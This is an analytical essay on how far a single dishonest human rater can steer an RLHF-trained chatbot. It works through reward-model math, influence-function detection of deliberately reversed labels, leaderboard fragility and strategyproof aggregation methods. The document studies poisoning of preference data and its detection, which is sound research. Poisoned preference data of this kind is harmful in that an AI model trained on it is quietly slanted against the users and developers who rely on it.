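Researchers can detect purpose in a group by telling only some people what their choices will be used for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Across five experiments, participants who knew that their decisions would train an AI changed their behavior to teach it to make fair offers, even when they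 could not benefit themselves.

These participants weren't misreporting, since the task was only to accept or reject offers. It is also unclear how deliberate the change was. Those who had trained the AI kept up the new behavior in a later session, after learning that their choices would no longer be used. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people training an AI rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more, and concluded that they were relying more on intuition than on calculation. Some raters may therefore shift their judgments to influence a model without quite realizing it, which would fall outside the definition.

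The best evidence that an individual rater misreported would come from outside the labels. A rater's message to a friend about marking down every answer that favors a certain policy would show both knowledge and purpose. A later admission would be somewhat weaker evidence, because a dismissed contractor might boast about sabotage that never happened. Investigators could check either claim against the rater's labels on that topic.

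## How much one rater can change a model

A rater's share of the comparisons can differ greatly in size from their effect on the reward model's scores, and that effect can differ greatly from their effect on the chatbot's answers. Depending on what the other raters think, someone who makes a few percent of the comparisons can have almost no effect on the answers or can change the answer most users get.

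### One rater who switches sides

Suppose a question has two common answers, A and B, and one rater makes 2.5% of the comparisons between them, the average share in InstructGPT's pool of about 40 raters. This rater always chooses A, though they would always choose B if they judged honestly. The other raters split evenly.

The other raters' votes for A make up half of 97.5%, or 48.75% of the total. If the rater is honest, A gets only those votes. If the rater switches, A gets 51.25%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A goes from about 0.05 points behind B to about 0.05 points ahead. Either way, the reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores.

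The chatbot's behavior changes much more. Reinforcement learning in effect divides the gap by beta, the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model, and then exponentiates the result. With beta at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, a shift of 2.5 percentage points among the raters raises the chance that a user gets A from about 38% to 62%, an increase of more than 24 points.

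The same switch does very little if the other raters already lean clearly one way:

| Other raters who favor A | Chance of A if the rater honestly picks B | Chance of A if the rater switches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 55% | 81% | 92% |
| 60% | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| 70% | 99.95% | 99.99% |

In the last row, the rater's dishonesty cuts B from about one answer in 2,100 to about one in 6,900, but users get A more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. A rater with a 2.5% share can change which answer has the majority only if the others' support for A is between 48.7% and 51.3%. The second premise, that a member of a small pool is pivotal, therefore holds for near-ties but not when the other raters broadly agree.

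Switching from always choosing B to always choosing A is also the largest change this rater can make. If the other raters are evenly split, a rater who would honestly choose A three times in four but exaggerates by choosing it every time raises A's support by only 0.6 points. That increases the chatbot's chance of answering A from 56% to 62%.

### How strongly training amplifies a small shift

The size of the amplification depends on beta. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.01, the rater in the example would raise A from 0.7% to 99.3% of responses.

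A rater's effect also depends on the starting model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two answers with equal rewards keep their original relative odds however small beta is. If the starting model gave B nine times as often as A, the rater's switch would raise A only from 6% to 15% with beta at 0.1. A rater who favors an answer that the model rarely gives has to outweigh those starting odds as well as the other raters.

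Real chatbots match these figures only roughly, but there is good evidence that they often give the same answer where several would do. When Slocum and colleagues trained a small open model on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and had it write 100 very short stories about a doctor, it frequently gave the doctor the same name. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models gave the same option more than 94% of the time on prompts that called for a random choice among equal options. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and the dataset, a model's answers can also be more varied than the human answers it should match.

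How much one rater can change a model's answers depends on how strongly the model already favors one of them. The rater in the worked example multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which is enough to change which answer is more common when the odds are nearly even. On some of the random-choice prompts, however, the favored option led by more than 14 points on a natural-logarithm scale, or odds of over a million to one. The same rater would make no visible difference against a lead of that size.

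### Average influence and the number of near-ties

Amplification concentrates a rater's influence on a few questions without adding much to the total. Suppose the other raters' support for A were spread evenly across many questions, from none to unanimous. With beta at 1, the chatbot matches the raters' votes, so the dishonest rater would shift its answers by 2.5 percentage points on every question. With beta at 0.1, the average shift would be 2.6 points, but nearly all of it would come from questions where the other raters were almost evenly split.

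Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a similar result with a more general method. They define a model's impact as a single vector that summarizes its effects on people's welfare across all the questions it answers. Each rater has an ideal impact. Under their assumptions, a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons has an impact equal to the average of these ideals, weighted by each rater's share of the labels, so a rater with 2.5% of the labels gets 2.5% of the weight.

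The result assumes that raters always pick the answer they prefer, that each rater's share is the same on every kind of question, and that preferences depend additively on an answer's features. It also assumes that the model chooses between answers at the rates the fitted formula predicts, as it would with beta at 1. Real training breaks all of these assumptions to some degree. Still, the result is a sensible starting point for estimating a rater's average influence, and it shows why changing one particular answer is easier than changing the model in general.

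The number of questions that are near-ties is harder to establish. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in Anthropic's data. If raters split by the same proportion on every pair of answers, that rate would imply a split of about 75 to 25, and a rater with a 2.5% share would almost never matter. But the same rate would result if raters were unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the other 74%. In the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, 11% and 15% of pairs had raters with strong preferences on opposite sides. But each pair had only three to five judgments, which is too few to distinguish a 50–50 split from a 65–35 one.

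Careless labeling shrinks the majority's lead, which produces more near-ties and gives a consistently dishonest rater more influence. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20 to 40% of preference data is noisy. Suppose that 70% of the other raters favor A, but 30% of their labels are reversed at random. A's measured support among them falls to 58%. The dishonest rater's switch then moves the chatbot from about 93% A to 97.5%. With clean labels, it would have stayed above 99.9%.

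### Busy raters and items with few judgments

The 2.5% figure assumes that raters contribute equally, but some have contributed much more. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answered questions by searching the web, reports that the top five of 56 contractors provided around half the data, an average of about 10% each. If the other raters were evenly split, a rater with a 10% share who switched from B to A would raise how often the chatbot gives A from 12% to 88%, with beta at 0.1. Such a rater could reverse the majority whenever the others' support for A was between 44% and 56%, a range more than four times as wide as for a rater with a 2.5% share.

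On a single item, one person's share is often far larger than that. It was 100% for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, and it is still large in some recent projects. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents to handle personal information appropriately, collected judgments from two to six people on each training prompt. The median was two, so on a typical prompt each person supplied half the judgments. The test prompts had a median of three.

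If a reward model were trained only on one rater's vote for response A over response B, the best-fitting gap between their rewards would be infinite, because A would have 100% of the votes. In practice, a single vote has less effect because the model has to fit thousands of other comparisons with the same parameters, and developers usually add a term to the loss that keeps rewards from growing too large.

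According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, it is common to collect several judgments on each item and keep only the majority's verdict. This protects clear-cut items well, but on close ones it can increase a single person's influence. Suppose one of 40 equally busy raters is dishonest and each item goes to three raters, so that each rater sees 7.5% of the items. If opinion is evenly divided, the other two raters disagree half the time, which lets the dishonest rater decide 3.75% of all labels, more than their 2.5% share of the votes. If 90% of raters favor the same answer, the other two disagree only 18% of the time, and the dishonest rater decides about 1.4% of the labels.

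### How one judgment affects other prompts

The worked example assumes the question has its own reward, fitted only to votes about A and B. A real reward model learns which features of an answer raters tend to like from all the comparisons together, so a dishonest vote can affect rewards on other prompts, and honest votes on those prompts can dilute its effect.

Suppose a rater wants the chatbot to argue for legalizing assisted dying, although the guideline calls for balance. Their votes for one-sided answers conflict with other raters' votes for balanced answers about abortion, gun control or immigration. If the reward model has learned to score balanced answers higher in general, a few votes on one subject may do little. They could have more effect if the model can distinguish assisted dying from the other subjects and was trained on few honest comparisons about it. A rater who always votes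 for longer answers affects prompts of every kind, but their votes compete with those of the entire pool.

Carryover also means that a near-tie among raters isn't always a near-tie in the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and tested them on 500 unseen examples from each of two datasets. The models favored one answer about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed, even when training included every rater's label, including minority votes. The models had presumably learned general cues, such as length or formatting, that favored one answer. One person's votes on a contested pair would then have to overcome a lead built from other comparisons, and a gap as small as 0.05 points may be unusual in practice.

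The other answers in the dataset can also affect which of two answers gets the higher reward. Under ideal conditions, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their average win rate against all the alternatives. Suppose raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to a third answer, C, 60% of the time, and B to C 68% of the time. A's average win rate is 57.5% and B's is 56.5%, so A gets the higher reward. If the dataset also includes a lightly reworded copy of C, which A and B each beat as often as they beat C, A's average rises to 58.3% and B's to 60.3%. B now gets the higher reward, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

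Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method has this weakness. They also ran a test in which language models rated answers to a single prompt. Adding near-copies of answers changed the standard method's rewards significantly more than those from their alternative, which gives less weight to answers that resemble others. A rater can therefore influence how A scores against B without ever comparing the two, and the same dishonest votes can have different effects in different datasets.

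The penalty for departing from the original model limits how much a single label can change the model. In *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that changing one entry in the data can multiply the probability of any answer by at most a fixed factor. The proof assumes that the data include enough comparisons covering the relevant kinds of answers. The worked example shows why that assumption matters. With evenly split votes and beta at 0.1, reversing one vote multiplies the odds of A by 1.04 if there are 1,000 comparisons, but by about 1.5 if there are only 100.

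A limit on one label is a weak limit on one rater, however, because each rater contributes many labels. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes this objection to guarantees that cover single data points. An average InstructGPT contractor ranked responses to about 830 prompts. If each prompt counts as one label, and each label could change an answer's probability by no more than about 1%, the limit for that contractor would be a factor of about 4,000, which would rule out almost nothing.

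### Tracing errors to individual labels

The most direct way to measure a label's effect is to train the reward model again without it and compare the results. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this is usually too expensive to do for every example in a large dataset. Influence functions, a technique from the statistics of outliers, estimate the answer without retraining:

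influence of a comparison = −(g_val · H⁻¹ · g)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on that comparison, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the fitted parameters. Multiplying g by the inverse of H estimates how far the parameters would move if the comparison counted for slightly more. The gradient of the loss on a separate set of trusted comparisons, g_val, shows whether that movement would help or hurt. A positive influence means that weighting the comparison more heavily would make the reward model worse at predicting the trusted judgments.

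Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether the method could find slanted labels. They made two versions of a set of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness. In one, they reversed 6.56% of the labels (about 980) to favor longer answers, and in the other, they reversed 4.17% (about 630) to favor sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user. They then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B on each version. They computed the influence of every label using two trusted sets, one of 2,629 comparisons in which the better answer was concise and one of 171 in which it was not sycophantic.

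A randomly chosen reversed label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time in the length experiment and 71% of the time in the sycophancy experiment. Chance would give 50%, and other scoring methods reached about 60% at best. The method is useful but far from precise. To catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, it would also flag a third of the unaltered ones, so only about one in seven flagged labels would actually have been reversed.

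Some of the unaltered labels were also wrong. Min and colleagues ran the method on Anthropic's original data, and people checked the 100 labels it rated most harmful. They judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with 13 wrong among 100 labels chosen at random. The method was therefore finding real errors, though it can't show whether a rater made them on purpose.

The experiment also shows that a modest number of slanted labels can make a reward model less accurate. With 6.56% of labels reversed to favor length, the model picked the better answer in 49.9% of the trusted concise comparisons, down from 58.5% with the original labels. The sycophantic labels reduced accuracy on the other trusted set from 62.6% to 55.6%. Other studies of deliberately corrupted feedback also find that small fractions of the data can noticeably affect a model. Still, 6.56% is more than the combined share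 of two average InstructGPT contractors, and every altered label pushed in the same direction. If the effect were proportional, a single contractor who reversed all of their 2.5% would have lowered the model's accuracy on the concise comparisons by about three percentage points.

A second experiment suggests that the damage is much smaller when measured across all kinds of answers. Min and colleagues simulated a non-expert who labeled 8,218 pairs of answers while giving the wrong weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They then used influence functions to adjust those weights toward a simulated expert's. This changed many labels and raised the non-expert's agreement with the expert by 15.8%, but it raised the accuracy of the resulting reward model by only 2.2%. Far fewer labels were reversed for length, yet they had a large effect on the comparisons that tested for that slant.

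Min and colleagues scored individual labels, not people. Adding up the scores for one rater's labels would roughly estimate that rater's effect, but this requires records of who judged what and a trusted set of comparisons that tests for the slant in question. In the length experiment, the detection score fell from 80% to 62% when the trusted comparisons came from a different dataset. With a pool of 40 raters, a developer could instead measure each rater's effect on the reward model's scores directly, by training the model 40 more times and leaving out a different rater each time. The developer would still have to train a chatbot on each version to learn what users would see.

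### Two votes out of 57,477

A handful of votes can decide a close contest even in a very large dataset. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined public leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to people's votes. On the best known of these, Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The researchers used a version of the influence method to find the votes that mattered most, then removed them and recalculated the scores exactly.

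| Leaderboard, with human votes | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, and removing three changed which models were in the top five. In the two votes that decided first place, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets affect the rankings more because the formula predicts them poorly. MT-bench's rankings were much harder to change, possibly because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Changing them required removing 2.74% of the data, slightly more than the average contractor's share of InstructGPT's data.

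Sensitivity depended mainly on how close the scores were, as in the worked example. But Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging set of votes after all the votes were in, and a rater can't know in advance which comparisons will be decisive. The study also removed votes rather than reversing them. Reversing a vote between two evenly matched models has twice the effect of removing it, but reversing an upset has little more effect than removing it, because nearly all of the effect comes from taking away the surprising result.

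A public ranking is also very different from a trained model. A leaderboard gives each chatbot one score, and when two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change can flip their order without changing the answers users get. A reward model scores countless possible answers, and a tiny change in its scores affects users only if reinforcement learning amplifies it. The study therefore shows that Bradley-Terry scores can be fragile near a tie, but not that two dishonest raters could alter a chatbot's behavior. Rankings can influence training indirectly, since developers use them to evaluate and design new models. Even then, a few votes could decide only between models that voters already found almost equally good.

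## What theory says about raters who try to steer the result

A rater who lies to change a model may have more effect by voting for something other than their favorite answer. Mechanism design is a branch of economics concerned with rules under which people gain nothing by lying. Since 2023, several research groups have applied it to RLHF, mostly to ask whether any training method can be strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

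### A model with k raters

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a pool of k raters who judge answers by d measurable features, such as accuracy or length. Each rater gives every feature a weight, which can be negative, and the reward for an answer is the weighted sum:

rᵢ(answer) = θᵢ₁ × (feature 1) + θᵢ₂ × (feature 2) + … + θᵢd × (feature d)

Here θᵢ is rater i's list of weights, whose overall size is at most B. The developer assigns each rater n pairs of answers in advance. Honest raters judge the pairs by their true weights, while strategic raters use invented ones.

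Raters in this model care only about the finished chatbot. Rater i's utility, Jᵢ, is the average reward of the chatbot's answers under i's true weights, and the developer wants to maximize welfare, the average of all the raters' utilities. A training method is strategyproof if, on average over the randomness in the labels,

Jᵢ(honest report, others' reports) ≥ Jᵢ(false report, others' reports)

for every rater, every false report and every combination of reports from the others.

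Two existing methods fail this test. Both estimate each rater's weights separately. The first, Pessimistic Social Welfare, then selects the answers with the highest total reward. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, rater 1 cares only about the first of two features and rater 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters report honestly, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the chatbot gives answer A, and rater 1 gets a reward of 0.5.

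Rater 1 can do better by pretending to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1. A's total then falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the chatbot gives B. Rater 1 gets 0.75 and rater 2 gets nothing. In a similar example, the same lie works against the second method, MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect the worst-off rater.

### One lie that destroys almost all the welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The rater does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

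Here is a constructed example with five raters and two possible answers. Four care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 2. The fifth cares only about how much an answer discusses a certain poet, with a weight of 1. None of them cares about semicolons. The method accepts weights of up to 10.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Discussion of the poet | 0 | 0.1 |
| Semicolons | 0 | 1 |
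| Total reward, all raters honest | 8 | 0.1 |
| Total reward if the fifth rater claims to care only about semicolons, with a weight of 10 | 8 | 10 |

The lie makes B the winner. The fifth rater gains 0.1, but the raters' true total reward drops from 8 to 0.1, a loss of nearly 99%.

Raters can easily exaggerate how strongly they feel, because the method infers strength of feeling from how consistently they choose. An honest rater who gives accuracy a weight of 2 picks the accurate answer over the inaccurate one 88% of the time. A rater who always picks the answer with more semicolons appears to give semicolons the largest weight the method allows.

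But the example depends on the honest raters having weak preferences. If each of the four had a weight of 10, A's total would be 40, and nothing the fifth rater reported could change the result. The general proof has the same limitation, because its honest raters have a combined weight no larger than the most one rater can claim.

Ordinary RLHF also offers some protection because it pools everyone's comparisons and counts each as one vote, no matter how strongly the rater claims to feel. If the five raters compared A and B directly and equally often, A would still get about 70% of the votes.

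### Lying under ordinary pooled training

Pooled training has a different weakness. Its ranking by average win rate is a voting rule known as the Borda count, as *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves for an idealized version with unlimited data. Under this rule, voters can sometimes gain by ranking a strong rival below candidates they like even less.

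In another constructed example, five raters compare every pair among four answers. Two rank the answers A, B, C, D, and three rank them B, A, C, D. B has an average win rate of 87% and A has 80%, so B gets the higher reward. If one of A's two supporters instead ranks B last, B's average falls to 73% and A wins. That rater's only false votes are for C and D over B.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, proving that pooled training is strategyproof if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match the ones users ask. The two results differ because they assume different things happen after the comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the chatbot chooses between two answers at the rates the fitted formula predicts, so each question works like a separate vote, and a false vote only moves that question's result away from the answer the rater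 prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that reinforcement learning finds the one answer with the highest reward, so a vote about B and C can affect whether users get A. Training with a small beta is closer to the second case.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, even under the first set of assumptions, a rater always gains by exaggerating if raters choose with some randomness, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. They also prove that there is no best lie, because a bigger exaggeration is always slightly better. The rater doesn't need to know what anyone else will report, but the rater's share of the data still limits the gain.

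### The price of making honesty the best policy

Strategyproof methods do exist. A developer could draw one rater by lot and train the chatbot to suit that person alone, a rule called random dictatorship. A report then matters only if its author is drawn, in which case the author should tell the truth. But the other raters' wishes count for nothing, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method can be about this wasteful. For any such method, there are preferences for which

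welfare achieved / best possible welfare ≤ 1/k

With 40 raters, that is 2.5%.

The proof relies on a result about elections that the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. If a rule picks one winner from voters' rankings and at least three candidates can win, either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking.

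Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into a training problem with one prompt, where each candidate is a possible answer. A rater gets a reward of 1 from their first choice, slightly less than 1 from their second, and almost nothing from the rest. If a training method is strategyproof, treating its chosen answer as the election's winner gives a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must either have a dictator or allow only two possible winners.

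Both options can produce far less total reward than another answer would. Suppose the dictator's favorite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. The method picks the dictator's favorite, for a total reward of 1, when the second choice would have given almost k. If the method can only choose between two fixed answers, the raters might all agree that two other answers are best, and every rater then gets little reward.

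Adding chance doesn't help in the worst case. A later theorem of Gibbard's implies that a strategyproof rule using chance must be a lottery over dictators and rules restricted to two candidates. Suppose each of 40 raters has a different favorite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Choosing the shared answer gives an average reward of 0.99. If a randomly chosen rater dictates the answer instead, that rater gets 1 and the other 39 get almost nothing, for an average of about 0.025.

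People's actual preferences may be much easier to reconcile. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights to real choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley dilemmas and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in all four datasets, and it lost less where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which way each feature should count but differed over how much it should count.

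### How a median resists an extreme report

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that gives up exact strategyproofness in return for better welfare. The developer estimates each rater's weights separately, as before, but takes the median weight on each feature instead of the sum. Suppose five raters' weights on answer length are −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average is 1.8 and the median is 2. If the rater who dislikes long answers reports −100, the average falls to −18, but the median stays at 2. That rater can move the median only by reporting a number above 2, which would make the chatbot favor length more.

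Using the median also prevents the lie about semicolons from changing the result. The five reported weights on semicolons are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, so the median is 0. The median weight on accuracy is 2, so the chatbot gives the accurate answer.

In practice the developer has to estimate each rater's weights from noisy comparisons. The full method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), sets a range of plausible weights around the best estimate of each rater's weights. It then chooses the chatbot that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with those ranges.

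If the developer knew every reported weight exactly, honesty would always be a rater's best choice. Estimation errors spoil this, because noise can make a mildly positive weight look negative, and a rater might exaggerate to prevent that. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most

C × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

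where C is a constant and κᵢ is larger when rater i's comparisons reveal little about features that the chatbot could change. If everything else stays the same, four times as many comparisons per rater halve the limit. The guarantee concerns temptation, not detection. A rater can still lie, but has little to gain from it if the limit is low.

The limit may not be low for a realistic workload, because the constant includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. That factor is about 10 if rewards can't exceed 2, and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. With rewards up to 10, dividing by the square root of an average InstructGPT contractor's 830 or so prompts would leave the limit far too high to rule out any lie.

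The method also needs some strong assumptions:

- Rewards are weighted sums of features that the developer already knows.
- The developer can raise or lower each feature of the chatbot's answers independently of the others.
- Each rater's comparisons cover all the kinds of answers that the chatbot might learn to give.
- The developer keeps a record of who made each comparison.

The second assumption, that features are independent, lets the method avoid the 1/k result. In the election proof, every answer is its own feature, and giving one answer more often means giving the others less often. When features are independent, the developer can settle each one separately, and a rater on the losing side of a feature can't win it by lying. But real features often conflict; for example, a chatbot can't always make an answer both more thorough and shorter.

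Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible welfare as both the number of raters and the number of comparisons from each rater grow. Quadrupling the number of raters roughly halves one source of error, but it quadruples another unless each rater also makes about 16 times as many comparisons.

The result also depends on the median approaching the average as the pool grows, which happens when preferences are symmetric but not in general. If 60 of 100 raters slightly dislike a feature (a weight of −1) and 40 strongly want it (a weight of 3), the average is 0.6 but the median is −1. The chatbot will avoid the feature even though including it would produce more welfare, and adding raters with the same mix of views won't change this. Using the median limits the influence of one person's extreme report, but it also leaves out how strongly a minority sincerely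 feels.

Pooled training can have the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a lot.

The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also limits the gain from lying without removing it. The paper concludes that a group of raters does best by truthfully naming its favorite answer, assuming the group cares only about how often the model gives that answer.

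### Groups that pay for a shared model

It is easier to imagine customers acting strategically than contractors doing so. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share the cost of adapting one model, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and preferences, and the provider maximizes the groups' total reward minus a penalty for changing the model too much.

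A group can nearly always gain by lying if its payment doesn't depend on its report. For example, a group that places some value on even its least favorite answer can gain by reporting a lower value for it. Sun and colleagues show that the provider can remove this incentive by charging each group for the loss its participation causes the others. Calculating the exact charges takes an extra training run for every group, so they also suggest approximations that take less computation.

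The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group favored harmless answers and the other favored humor. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated how much its preferences differed from the other group's got a model that fit its preferences better. With the charges in place, honesty gave the best overall result. The groups were reward models following strategies the researchers had chosen, so the experiment shows that lying would benefit a group without the charges, not that real customers would lie.

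This solution doesn't carry over easily to raters, because the developer pays them rather than charging them. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan start from the rater's side in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, and model effort as well as honesty.

### How far the theorems apply to paid raters

The theorems establish that a profitable lie exists in some situation, which says little about how often one exists. Mathematicians have looked for a minimum frequency in elections. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or nearly always picks one of two candidates. For four or more candidates, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, prove that if all rankings are equally likely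 and the rule treats candidates alike, some voter can gain by lying with a probability of at least

ε² / (10,000 × n³ × q³⁰)

where n is the number of voters, q is the number of candidates and ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. With 40 voters, four candidates and ε at 1, the minimum is about 1 in 10²⁷. The real frequency could be far higher, but this theorem gives no reason to expect that a given rater will ever have the opportunity.

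These results also count only the raters' welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population whose preferences the developer wants to follow, which was not true of InstructGPT's contractors. If raters like shorter answers than users do, a rater who exaggerates a taste for detail lowers welfare in the theorem by making the other raters worse off, but might improve the product for users.

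Some lies also require more knowledge than a rater is likely to have. To plan the lie about semicolons, the fifth rater had to know which answers were possible, how much the others cared about accuracy, that nobody cared about semicolons, and how the developer would combine the reports. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but the worker on Mercor's project didn't know which company's model she was training. Simple exaggeration is more realistic because it doesn't require such knowledge, but it is much less powerful.

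Raters may not care enough to lie. The model of Kleine Buening and colleagues leaves out pay, effort and the risk of dismissal, so its raters will lie for even a tiny improvement in the chatbot. A real rater with a small share of the data might not bother, and someone who will never use the model may have no preference about it. The theorems also give every rater a fixed set of weights, but Ghafouri and colleagues found many ratings with no stable preference behind them, which leaves the rater nothing to exaggerate.

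The biggest mismatch is that the theorems assume the developer wants to satisfy raters' preferences. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and the theorems fit only the last. When raters apply a guideline, the developer isn't trying to satisfy them all fairly, so it can ignore an unusual report without wronging anyone, and the 1/k loss no longer matters.

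A rater who dislikes the guideline can still misreport, but the median works better here than it does for preferences. If most raters read the guideline honestly and in roughly the same way, the median will be close to their shared reading, and one false report will hardly move it. Using the median also doesn't override a minority's preferences, because the developer never asked raters what they wanted.

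Some of the doubts about raters' knowledge and motive are weaker in a small pool. InstructGPT's contractors, who were in close contact with the researchers, could learn what the researchers and perhaps other contractors tended to prefer, and each supplied a large enough share of the ratings to affect a close question. Economists call a rule strategyproof in the large if the gain from lying shrinks toward zero as more people take part. *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) analyzes this idea for rules that assign items to people partly by lottery. A pool of 40 raters gets little of that protection, and so does the handful of specialists who judge one subject within a pool of thousands.

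The worst-case welfare loss from using a strategyproof method grows with the number of raters. Such a method might achieve only a quarter of the best possible welfare with four raters, 2.5% with 40, and 0.02% with 5,000. A developer with a huge pool would therefore risk the most welfare to remove an incentive to misreport that is probably already weak.

The theory understates raters' power in one respect. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer assigns every comparison in advance, but Anthropic's workers in 2022 chose their own subjects. A strategic rater among them could have gained influence by choosing a neglected subject, without lying about their preferences.

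## How labeling guidelines limit a rater's discretion

In the theorems, raters may report anything, but paid raters work under a guideline that some labels would plainly break. A rater's discretion on a task is the set of labels the rater could defend under the guideline. In a comparison there are at most three: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. If only one label is defensible, a dishonest label is also a visible mistake. If more than one is, a rater can give one while believing another, and nobody can prove it from that label alone. The fourth premise, that raters have room to misreport, therefore depends on how many tasks leave more than one defensible label, and on whether those tasks concern subjects that someone would want to influence.

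### What OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI published part of its instructions to InstructGPT's raters, who had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, uses clear language, doesn't ramble, and asks for clarification if the request is too confusing. A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the model should reject the premise rather than reply "It's not totally clear". A harmless answer avoids physical, psychological and social harm, and damage to property, the environment and "institutions or resources necessary to human wellbeing".

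For most tasks, raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could favor a more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. If two answers were similarly helpful but had different faults, raters ranked the one more likely to harm the user lower, or marked a tie if they couldn't tell which one that was. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The excerpt ends with an instruction to "use your best judgment".

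Here is a constructed test. A user writes that their city will vote on rent control next month and asks whether to support it. The rater has to rank five answers:

| Answer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Balanced | The main arguments on both sides, with no recommendation |
| Yes | A recommendation to vote for rent control, with accurate reasons |
| No | A recommendation to vote against it, with accurate reasons |
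| False | A recommendation to vote for it, plus a claim that no economist has ever found a drawback |
| Insulting | A recommendation to vote against it, plus a remark that tenants are freeloaders |

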